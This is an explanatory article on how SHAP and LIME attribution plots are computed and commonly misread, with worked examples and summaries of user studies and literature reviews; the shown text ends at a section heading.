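# Reading SHAP plots and other attribution explanations correctly: common errors and the expertise needed

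## What a SHAP value is and how the plots are made

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, such as a patient's estimated risk of dying within twenty years, it gives each input feature (age, sex, blood pressure and so on) a positive or negative number for its share of the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, taking the rule for dividing up a prediction from cooperative game theory. A free software package, also called SHAP, computes the numbers and draws them as charts. Readers often draw conclusions from these charts that the numbers don't justify. People disagree about whether the fault lies with untrained readers, the numbers themselves, or the providers who hand over the charts without instructions, and much of the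 answer depends on how the numbers are calculated and drawn.

SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed after a model has been trained and doesn't change the model. A linear model hardly needs one, because it multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can read a feature's role off its coefficient. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that tree ensembles and deep networks involve far too many operations for anyone to learn a feature's role by inspecting the parameters. For example, the mortality model that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained on an American health survey in *Explainable AI for Trees* adds up the outputs of 6,765 decision trees.

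People in this field use terms loosely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use "explanation" broadly, to also include rules, comparable cases and counterfactuals (accounts of what would have had to be different for the prediction to change). They use "attribution" more narrowly, to mean splitting one prediction into a number for each feature. SHAP values are attributions, and they are also local explanations because each set of values belongs to one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many cases. With SHAP, it is made by collecting many local explanations in a single chart.

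### The formula

Suppose that a company's profit on any given day depends on which employees turn up. Chen and colleagues use this case to introduce the formula, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley's work on many-player games in 1953. Write v(S) for the profit when the set S of employees comes in. To find out what employee i is worth, one could ask how far profit falls when i stays at home, but the answer depends on who else is there. Two people who can do the same job both look dispensable as long as the other is present. Shapley's rule takes every group S that leaves out i, measures how much profit rises when i joins, and averages the rises:

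φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that does not contain i

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of player i, d is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula therefore averages what player i adds on arrival over every possible order. With three players there are six orders. Player i comes first in two of them and last in two, so the empty set and the set of both other players each get a weight of one third, and the two sets with a single member get one sixth each.

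For a model, the features are the players and the prediction takes the place of the profit. A trained model, however, needs a value for every input, and v(S) has no meaning until someone decides what the model "predicts" when it has only the features in S. The rule that settles this is the value function. The usual rule fills in the unknown features from background data, a set of reference cases, and averages the resulting predictions:

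v(S) = the average, over all background cases b, of f(features in S from the explained case, all other features from b)

The choice of background cases changes the SHAP values. The rule above is called marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP instead fills in feature values that are likely given the known features, and it produces different SHAP values unless the features are independent of one another.

With no features known, v is simply the average prediction over the background data, the base value. With all of them known, v is the prediction itself. In any order of arrival the additions lead from the first number to the second, and so their averages do too:

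prediction = base value + the sum of all SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It makes every SHAP value a share of the difference between this prediction and the base value. In a linear model with marginal SHAP, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. A feature with a large positive coefficient therefore has a SHAP value of zero for a person who is exactly average on it, and a negative one for a person who is below average.

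Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only the Shapley formula satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that a missing feature get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present. The theorem takes the value function v as given, so it doesn't determine which v to use, a choice that Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

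### A worked example

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The last term is an interaction, so the effect of x₁ on the output depends on the value of x₂. The case to explain is (1, 1), and the background data is the single point (0, 0). A known feature keeps its value of 1, and an unknown one takes the value 0. Each of the two features can be known or unknown, which gives four coalitions.

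| Known features | Input to the model | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 4 |

The two features can arrive in either order. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 − 0 = 2, and x₂ then adds 4 − 2 = 2. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1 − 0 = 1, and x₁ then adds 4 − 1 = 3. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. The SHAP value of x₂ is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5. The base value is 0, so the base value plus the two SHAP values is 0 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, which is the prediction.

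The interaction term equals 1 at the point (1, 1), and whichever feature is added second gets all of it. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 on average. The value for x₁ is therefore 2.5, with 2 from the term 2x₁ and 0.5 from the product, and the value for x₂ is 1.5, with 1 from the term x₂ and 0.5 from the product. The split is equal even though x₁ counts for twice as much in the rest of the model. A reader who sees only the 2.5 can't tell that part of it depends on x₂. To separate the parts, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, defined SHAP interaction values, a square table with a row and a column for every feature. In this example, the diagonal holds the separate effects, 2 and 1, and the other two cells hold 0.5 each.

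People seem to find the equal split natural. In the same paper, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk a small decision tree for the risk of a disease. The risk was 80 for a person with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. When asked to divide the 60-point rise above the average between the two symptoms, the largest group gave 30 to each, as SHAP does. This evidence is thin because the tree had only two features and the participants assigned the credit themselves, which is a different task from interpreting a chart someone else made.

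A variant of the same tree shows why consistency matters. It adds 10 points of risk for a cough, with or without fever, so cough now matters more than fever, and the tree splits on cough first. An older method, which the paper calls Saabas after its originator, follows a person's path down the tree and attributes the change in the average prediction at each split to the feature used there. For a person with both symptoms, the Saabas value for cough drops from 40 to 25, although the model now relies on cough more. The SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35, and that for fever stays at 30.

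### Computing the values, and how LIME differs

The formula runs over all subsets of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Software therefore uses faster methods. The simplest is to draw some orders of arrival at random and average over those. KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper, draws subsets and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are present; with the right weights, the coefficients are the SHAP values. Both methods work for any model, but both leave some sampling noise, so a second run can give slightly different numbers. TreeSHAP avoids this noise by using the structure of decision trees. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that computing interaction values for one kidney-disease dataset with general-purpose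 methods would have taken more than three years of processor time. TreeSHAP has two versions. As Chen and colleagues explain, one computes marginal SHAP exactly and the other only approximates conditional SHAP, so two analysts who both report "TreeSHAP values" for one model may be reporting different quantities.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced a year before SHAP in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also produces one number per feature, but it does so by fitting a second model. It makes many altered copies of the case to be explained, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, normally a linear one with few features, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original case. The simple model's coefficients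 are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g as an approximation of the original model f, πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to the case x, and Ω penalises complicated models.

Such an explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME gave high weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

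The two-feature example shows how LIME differs from SHAP. Suppose LIME uses the four inputs in the table and halves an input's weight for each feature switched off. The best linear fit then has coefficients of about 2.67 and 1.67 and an intercept of about −0.44. At the point (1, 1) these add up to 3.89, while the model's output is 4. If the weights fall off faster, the coefficients approach 3 and 2, the slopes of the model at that point. LIME's numbers thus depend on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses, and they need not sum to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee attributed this mismatch to LIME's weights, which its designers had chosen by rule of thumb, and derived KernelSHAP by working out which weights make the numbers sum to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

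### The units on the axis

SHAP values have the same units as the output they explain. For a model of house prices, the unit is a currency. For a classifier, which estimates the probability that a case belongs to a class, the unit is often log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. According to the documentation page for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the package by default uses this scale to explain classifiers from XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles.

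Log-odds suit the method because XGBoost adds up the outputs of its trees on that scale and converts the total to a probability only at the end. The conversion is nonlinear, so the same SHAP value can change the probability by different amounts. A SHAP value of 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% if it takes the total from 0 to 1, but only from 95% to 98% if it takes the total from 3 to 4. A negative SHAP value means only that the feature lowered the total, which may still be far above zero. The probability is below 50% only when the total is below zero.

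### Plots of a single prediction

A waterfall plot has one row per feature and reads from the bottom up. The lowest bar starts at the base value, each later bar starts where the one below it ends, and the top bar ends at the prediction. The length of each bar shows the size of the feature's SHAP value. Bars for positive values are red and point right, while bars for negative values are blue and point left. Grey text beside each feature's name gives its value in this case. For the two-feature example, the lower bar would belong to x₂ and run from 0 to 1.5, and the upper bar would belong to x₁ and run from 1.5 to 4. According to the SHAP reference page for this plot, features are ordered by the magnitude of their SHAP values, and the smallest are merged into one bar at the bottom when there are more features than the chart has room for (ten rows by default). The order of the bars therefore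 reflects only size, not any sequence of steps inside the model.

A force plot shows the same numbers in one horizontal strip. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, features that push the prediction higher are red and those that push it lower are blue. The two groups meet at the prediction. The SHAP documentation describes two settings that affect what a reader sees. By default, the plot labels only features whose SHAP value is larger than 5% of the sum of all the absolute values, so a force plot for a model with many features may name only a few. An analyst can also switch the tick labels from log-odds to probabilities, but the segment lengths stay in log-odds, so two segments of equal length can represent very different changes in probability. The same function can also place many force plots side by side as a stacked chart of a whole dataset.

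A local bar plot drops the running total and draws each SHAP value as a bar from zero.

### Plots of many predictions

The documentation for SHAP's waterfall plot gives an example of why explaining one prediction is seldom enough. The model estimates whether a person in American census data from the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the estimate, which looks odd because capital gains are income. A waterfall plot cannot show how the estimate would change with a different gain. A plot of many people shows that, in this model, small capital gains lower the estimate more than having none. The documentation does not explain why, but suggests examining the data more closely and training the model more carefully.

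The simplest chart over many cases is the global bar plot. The documentation page for SHAP's *bar plot* defines the length of a bar as the feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average over all cases after the signs are ignored. The plot therefore doesn't show the direction of the effect or how it is distributed across cases. A feature that shifts every prediction by 0.1 gets the same bar as one that shifts a single prediction in a hundred by 10 and has no effect on the others.

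The summary plot, or beeswarm plot, shows the SHAP values for individual cases, whereas the bar plot shows only an average for each feature. It has one row per feature, with one dot per case in each row.

- **Row order.** The feature with the largest mean absolute SHAP value is at the top. The chart shows ten rows unless the analyst asks for more.
- **Horizontal position.** A dot's place along the axis is the SHAP value of that feature for that case. Dots to the right of zero are cases in which the feature raised the prediction above where it would otherwise have been in the sum, and dots to the left are cases in which it lowered it.
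- **Colour.** The colour shows the feature's own value in that case, from blue for low to red for high.
- **Vertical piling.** Dots that would land on the same spot pile up, so a thick part of the row marks many cases with similar SHAP values. Within a row, height has no other meaning.

Red and blue mean different things in different charts from the same package. In a waterfall or force plot, red marks a positive SHAP value, but in a summary plot it marks a high value of the feature, so a red dot can have a negative SHAP value. For a feature with two categories, the colours in a summary plot depend on which category the analyst coded as the higher number. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, men are blue and women are red.

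The order of the rows is a choice, and it deserves as much attention as the dots. The documentation page for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* notes that ordering by mean absolute SHAP value favours features with a broad, moderate effect over those with a rare, large one, and offers ordering by the largest absolute value as an alternative. In the census model, age has the largest mean, but capital gain has the largest effect on any single person. In the mortality model, built on 14,407 people and 79 features, many medical measurements have low average importance but long tails of dots stretching to the right. The dots in these tails are people for whom one abnormal reading raised the predicted risk a great deal. Lundberg and colleagues observed that the rare large effects always stretched towards higher risk, and took this to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few to live unusually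 long.

A dependence plot, which the package calls a scatter plot, shows a single feature. Each dot is again a case. The horizontal axis is the feature's value, the vertical axis is its SHAP value, and a pale histogram along the bottom shows where the data are plentiful. In the mortality model, the plot for systolic blood pressure bends upwards where the risk begins to climb. It also has vertical spread, because the many people with a recorded pressure of 180 have different SHAP values for it. According to the documentation page for SHAP's *scatter plot*, such spread occurs because interactions in the model give the same feature value different effects for different people. To find the other feature involved, the analyst colours the dots by a second feature and looks for a pattern. For blood pressure, that feature is age, and high pressure adds more to the predicted risk early in life than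 late in life.

When a feature takes part in no interactions, the points in its dependence plot show no spread at a given feature value. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, showed that when a boosted-trees model treats a feature additively in this way, its dependence plot is the same curve as its partial dependence plot, moved up or down. A partial dependence plot is an older chart that shows the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value for every case in the data, repeated for each possible value.

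In the two-feature model, the vertical spread in the dependence plot for x₁ is half the size of the interaction. Against the background point (0, 0), the SHAP value of x₁ is 2x₁ + ½x₁x₂. Among cases with x₁ = 1, it is 2 when x₂ = 0 and 2.5 when x₂ = 1, a vertical gap of 0.5. But switching x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the effect of x₁ on the model's output by 1, from 2 to 3. The SHAP formula assigns the other half of the interaction to x₂, so it appears as spread in the dependence plot for x₂.

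## What readers wrongly infer from summary plots and local explanations

SHAP gives each feature only half of a two-way interaction, so a SHAP value does not measure what would happen if the feature were removed, though that is a very natural way to read it. Other common readings fail for different reasons, but all of them are out-of-scope inferences, meaning conclusions that the explanation shown cannot support, whether or not they are true. Many are true for simple models, which probably helps them persist.

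### "Removing the feature would change the output by its SHAP value"

In the two-feature model f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, explained at (1, 1) against the background point (0, 0), the SHAP value of x₁ is 2.5 and that of x₂ is 1.5. Setting x₁ to 0 while x₂ stays at 1 lowers the output from 4 to 1, a fall of 3. Setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 lowers it from 4 to 2, a fall of 2. The two falls add up to 5, more than the prediction of 4, because setting either feature to 0 removes the interaction term, so both falls include it. The SHAP values must sum to 4 here, so they include it only once.

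The gap between a feature's SHAP value and the effect of removing it can be far larger. In the fever-and-cough tree from the Mechanical Turk experiment, each symptom has a SHAP value of 30, but removing the fever lowers the risk by the full 80. When features are redundant, SHAP values can instead overstate the effect of removal. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a patient has at least one of two warning signs and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both signs, each gets a SHAP value of 0.5 against a background case with neither, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

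The value of 2.5 means only that x₁ adds 2.5 to the output, relative to the background point, when averaged over both orders in which the features can become known. To find the effect of setting x₁ to 0, a reader can run the model with x₁ at 0. With a single background point, that effect and the SHAP value are guaranteed to agree only if the model is additive (a sum of functions of single features) and the new value is the background value.

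### "A negative value means that the feature should be raised"

A SHAP bar doesn't show whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, though a loan applicant who sees a long blue bar beside "income" may well conclude that a higher income would have helped. For example, a model with one feature, f(x) = x², and two background points, −2 and 2, has a base value of 4. The prediction is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, so the SHAP value in each case is 1 − 4 = −3. Raising x by 1 increases the prediction from 1 to 4 in the first case and reduces it from 1 to 0 in the second. Someone who wants a higher output therefore needs opposite advice in the two cases, even though the explanations are identical.

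With only one feature, neither interaction nor correlation can be the cause. The SHAP value is the difference between the prediction and an average, so it does not depend on the model's slope at x. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would distinguish the two cases, because its coefficient approximates the slope, which is 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. A reader who interprets SHAP values like LIME coefficients will therefore misread them.

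Even in a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value doesn't show which way a feature would have to change to raise the score. A negative value can mean too little of something that raises the score or too much of something that lowers it. An applicant with a negative value for income may need to earn more, while one with a negative value for existing debt may need to owe less. The capital-gains example from the census model is even harder to interpret, because small gains lowered the estimate more than having none. The −3 means only that, at this value of x, the output is 3 below the background average.

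### "The feature in the top row matters most"

Summary plots encourage readers to treat the top feature as the most important without qualification, and so does some teaching material. SHAP's tutorial on these plots, *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot*, calls the top feature of a diabetes model "the most important variable", but it ranks first by one particular measure, the mean absolute SHAP value.

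Suppose an analyst explains a hospital model's risk scores against a single reference patient. Feature A shifts every patient's score by 0.2, sometimes up and sometimes down. Feature B, a rare diagnosis, adds 3 to the scores of the 5% of patients who have it and nothing to the others. The mean absolute value is 0.2 for A and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for B, so A appears above B in the summary plot, although B counts fifteen times as much for a patient with the diagnosis. The order also depends on which patients are in the data. At a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the diagnosis, the same model would give B a mean of 0.3 and B would move to the top. The order in the first plot shows only that A moves predictions more than B on average over the plotted cases, not which feature matters more for a particular patient or group.

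In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) used real data to compare the usual ranking of features, by mean absolute SHAP value, with three others: by range (the largest SHAP value minus the smallest), by typical range (the 95th percentile minus the 5th), and by how often a feature is among the three largest attributions for a case. In a model of who earns $50,000 a year, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%.

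They also studied how developers use such rankings. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten people who built models and had experience with interpretability tools. All ten used the standard ranking in their work, though some already knew its weaknesses. Seven came back for the main study, in which each worked through two notebooks about one model. The first notebook had the standard bar plot, a summary plot and a dependence plot for every feature. The second added the three other rankings. With each notebook, participants described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

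With the first notebook, most participants based their answers on the three to five features at the top of the bar plot, even though the summary plot beside it showed how uneven the effects were. With the second notebook, they became less sure. Five of the seven looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, either to learn something new about the model or to start debugging it. One participant investigated a feature from the top-three ranking and found a group of patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably reflects missing or mistyped values.

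The study is small, and everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the added doubt may come from taking a second look. Okeson and colleagues also didn't score the answers, so the study doesn't show whether participants were right more often when they were less certain. Their behaviour with the first notebook is more telling, because they were experienced and had the full distributions in front of them, yet still worked from the ranking. Several also said that comparing four rankings might take more time than their jobs allow.

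### "The dependence plot rises, so the prediction rises with age"

If the SHAP values for age rise from left to right in a dependence plot, the model would not necessarily give an older version of the same patient a higher risk. Readers may infer that it would because the plot looks like an ordinary graph of cause and response.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, tested this inference on a public heart-disease dataset. They trained a boosted model of 100 trees, each up to three splits deep, to predict whether a patient has the disease. One patient, aged 43, had a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. Most patients of about that age had values between −0.3 and −0.1, while those aged 53 had values around zero. A doctor could easily conclude from this that ten more years would raise this patient's predicted risk.

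To check such conclusions, Günther and colleagues drew a SHAP dependence plot for age using one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the SHAP values rose with age. They then drew that patient's ICE curve, which shows how the model's prediction changes as age varies and every other feature stays fixed. The curve fell, so the model would have predicted a lower risk for this patient at an older age, although the dependence plot suggested the opposite.

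A dependence plot shows only one of the SHAP values that make up a prediction. When age changes, the SHAP values of other features can change too. Günther and colleagues point to exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion), whose SHAP value ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who all had it. Something other than the angina caused this variation, and age may have contributed.

A feature's SHAP dependence plot can rise while the model's prediction falls. Suppose a made-up model is f = 3x₁ − 4x₁x₂, with (0, 0) as the only background point, and we plot only cases where x₂ = 1. The prediction for these cases is 3x₁ − 4x₁ = −x₁, so it falls by 1 for every unit increase in x₁. SHAP gives x₁ its own term and half of the interaction, 3x₁ − 2x₁ = x₁, so the dependence plot for x₁ is a straight rising line with no scatter. The other half of the interaction, −2x₁, goes to x₂ and appears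 in its dependence plot as vertical spread among the points at x₂ = 1.

This cannot happen in an additive model. If f is a sum of functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the SHAP value of each feature is its own function minus that function's average. Changing age then changes only the SHAP value of age, and the prediction moves by the same amount. Günther and colleagues confirmed this with a model of 300 trees with one split each, so no tree could combine two features. All the SHAP values for age lay on a single line, and the ICE curve followed it. They also proved the converse, that a model is additive if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature.

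Few models in practice are fully additive. Yet in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article on the SHAP documentation site, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues tell readers that an increasing pattern of dots means a higher predicted probability for larger values of the feature, without mentioning the additivity condition. The trees in their model can split twice in a row, which is enough for interactions. A rising dependence plot for age shows that, among the cases plotted, those with higher ages tend to have higher SHAP values for age. The right chart for the effect of age on a patient's prediction is the ICE curve. Günther and colleagues want providers to attach bounds based on such curves to the plot, as part of what they call an explanation card.

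### "What holds for this case holds for the model"

A single waterfall plot may be a poor sample of how a model works, though people who receive one tend to treat it as representative. When Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit on the same heart-disease data, they found a patient whose nearest neighbours had SHAP values for age that were positive for some and negative for others, even among neighbours of the same or nearly the same age. A doctor who saw only this patient's explanation would have learned almost nothing about the explanation for the next patient.

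Looking at more explanations helps less than readers might hope. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked whether people without technical training overestimate how much they learn about a model from explanations of single predictions. Psychologists had already found that people think they understand how everyday devices and natural phenomena work until they have to explain them, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth.

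Participants played private lenders on a loan platform. A random forest, trained on seven features from a dataset of 614 loan requests, predicted each borrower's risk of default. The screen showed a table of 16 requests with their predicted risks, and shaded each cell red or blue according to its SHAP value. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the base value of 32%. Participants could load new sets of requests and enter invented ones to see the model's predictions. Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers did it alone.

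At each stage they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then wrote down how they thought it worked and took an eight-question test. In six questions they placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and in the other two they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. At the end they saw their results.

| Stage | With a moderator (40 people) | Alone (107 people) |
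|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Guessing would have given 1.86 correct answers on average, so people had learned a little. Between exploring the table and seeing their scores, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their ratings. Those working alone hardly changed their ratings until they saw their scores.

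Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their remarks show how the errors arose. They noticed that features interacted but misjudged how much. One concluded from a few cases that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk, and missed that gender also played a part. Some assumed that a feature's effect must keep moving in one direction, for example as the number of dependents rose from zero to two, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

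The experiment had no group that took the test without seeing SHAP values, so it can't show whether the explanations helped people predict the model, only that they raised people's confidence above what their scores later justified. Some of the final drop may be ordinary disappointment at a low mark. The participants were lay users, so the results are little evidence about analysts. Still, the task was about as easy as such tasks get, with seven features that each took only a few values. An explanation supports a statement about a single prediction, and Chromik and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people can combine sixteen explanations by eye into an accurate picture of the model.

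### "The bar shows a probability, or a gain in accuracy"

Chromik and colleagues could show SHAP values in percentage points because they explained the predicted probability itself. Explanations of boosted classifiers are usually in log-odds, and a reader who takes those for probabilities gets the direction right but the size wrong. For example, Günther and colleagues computed the age value of −0.22 for the 43-year-old heart patient from the model's raw output, which for a boosted classifier is normally log-odds. A shift of 0.22 in log-odds changes a probability by at most about 5.5 percentage points, but a reader could think the patient's age lowered the predicted risk by 22 points.

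Readers can make a similar mistake with the base value. Suppose the background data consist of two cases with predicted log-odds of 0 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 50% and 98%. The average probability is 74%, but the base value is the average log-odds, 2, which converts to 88%. An analyst who reported 88% as the average predicted risk would overstate it by 14 percentage points.

A SHAP value on the log-odds scale is correctly described in terms of odds. A bar of 0.7 multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, compared with the same sum without that bar, whatever the other bars add up to. Some applied papers state the scale. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, a study of Chinese hospital notes, defines its SHAP values as contributions to the log-odds of the positive class.

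Readers also wrongly infer from a long bar that the feature makes the model more accurate. SHAP values divide up the model's output, and their formula doesn't use the true outcomes. Suppose the outcome is exactly x₁, and a badly trained model computes x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₂ is a coin flip worth +1 or −1. Over a large set of cases, x₂ has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5, which gives it a sizeable bar in the summary plot. But x₂ causes all of the model's error, since the mean squared error is 0.25 with the x₂ term and zero without it.

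A useful feature can be dispensable too, if others carry the same information. Ma and Tourani (2020) relate Shapley values to conditional independence in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*. A feature is conditionally independent of the outcome if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. In principle, an analyst can drop such a feature and retrain without losing accuracy, however large its SHAP values were in the original model. To measure a feature's contribution to accuracy, an analyst has to retrain without it and compare the test scores, or use a method that divides up the model's error instead of its output. Sarpong and Commey list one such method, SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the loss (the measure of error).

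### "The feature causes the outcome"

The most consequential misreading is to treat an explanation of the model as a claim about the world. A reader sees that a feature raises the predicted chance of an outcome and concludes that changing the feature would change the outcome. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) lists this belief among the invalid interpretations that researchers have documented.

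Dillon and colleagues wrote their article to warn against reading SHAP plots as evidence of cause and effect. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so that they knew the true causes of renewal, and trained a model to predict who would renew. They then compared the model's SHAP plots with the true effects.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Source of the difference |
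|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewal | None; running into bugs lowers renewal | Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more |
| Discount | Larger discount, less renewal | Small and positive | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewal | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
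| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | The model credits part of the effect to customer interactions, which the calls produce |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewal | Positive | No important difference |

The model is still useful for forecasting revenue, because customers who report bugs do renew more often, and a finance department should use that fact. But the same plot can mislead a team that uses it to decide what to change. A manager would probably reject a proposal to add bugs, but a proposal to spend more on advertising would sound reasonable, even though the extra spending would achieve nothing in this simulation.

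The estimated effect of the regional economy was correct because the economy was independent of the other features and of anything unmeasured that affects renewal. Causal claims about other features need more than the model. The analyst first has to use knowledge of the subject to set out which variables influence which, then measure and adjust for every confounder, meaning anything that affects both the feature and the outcome.

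Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning to estimate the effect of advertising on renewal. One model predicts advertising spend from the other variables, and a second predicts renewal from the same variables. A third step tests whether the two models' prediction errors are related. The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same technique wrongly gave a large negative effect, because the data didn't include a confounder, the customer's need for the product. In such a case the analyst needs an experiment, or some accident that makes the feature vary at random.

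A feature can even get a negative attribution when it has no direct or hidden link to the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts diabetes from blood glucose and carbohydrate intake. Both diabetes and a heavy meal raise glucose. Suppose, for simplicity, that glucose equals diabetes severity plus carbohydrates in suitable units. The best prediction of severity is then glucose minus carbohydrates, so a patient who has eaten more carbohydrates than average gets a negative SHAP value for them. The value is negative because the meal accounts for part of the high glucose reading, not because carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

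In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, an assessment of the risk of falling was among the top predictors of heart attack, possibly because it was a proxy for age and frailty. Some blood-pressure drugs also had high SHAP values for predicting high blood pressure. Patients were probably taking these drugs because they already had the condition, but their records lacked the diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, the team removed those patients and retrained the model.

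In a more alarming example, *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports that more severe self-harm predicted less severe suicidal thoughts. The researchers attribute this to clinicians' notes on complicated cases, which may stress one symptom over another. Their explanation is a plausible guess, and a clinician who read the plot causally would draw a dangerous conclusion. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns in its discussion that high SHAP importance for embryo quality or the woman's age is no evidence that changing either would change the chance of a live birth.

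### How often published research makes the jump from model to world

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. Human coders and a language model classified each paper, and the team settled the disagreements. They counted a paper as problematic if it treated an explanation of the model as evidence about the outcome itself, for instance by writing that a variable with positive SHAP values "has a facilitative effect" on the outcome. They found 42.5% of the papers problematic. The rate was 16.1% (nine papers) among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125.

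The standard covers causal misreadings and also papers that claim only that a feature is associated with the outcome in the data. A paper can count as problematic even if its conclusion is true. To find out how often such conclusions hold, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets with known relationships and compared those relationships with the explanations of well-tuned models. The explanations often matched the truth on average, but the results varied widely and some were badly off, even where the model predicted well. Models with almost the same accuracy could also give clearly different explanations of the same data. Correlation between features contributed most to the errors.

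The 42.5% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out papers whose only mistake was to read a rising dependence plot as a rising prediction. Wang and colleagues accept the claim that feature values with larger SHAP values lead to larger predictions as a legitimate statement about the model, but the heart-disease example shows that this can be false even for the model. 75.4% of the papers drew conclusions about direction.

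## The view that attributions are sound when their assumptions are stated and the reader is trained

On one view, attributions are like p-values, which are well defined even though scientists misread them, as they do SHAP plots. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. Many scientists mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but universities teach students how to read it. On this view, each attribution is also the correct answer to a definite question, and errors arise because readers lack training and analysts don't state their assumptions.

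### Attributions as summary statistics

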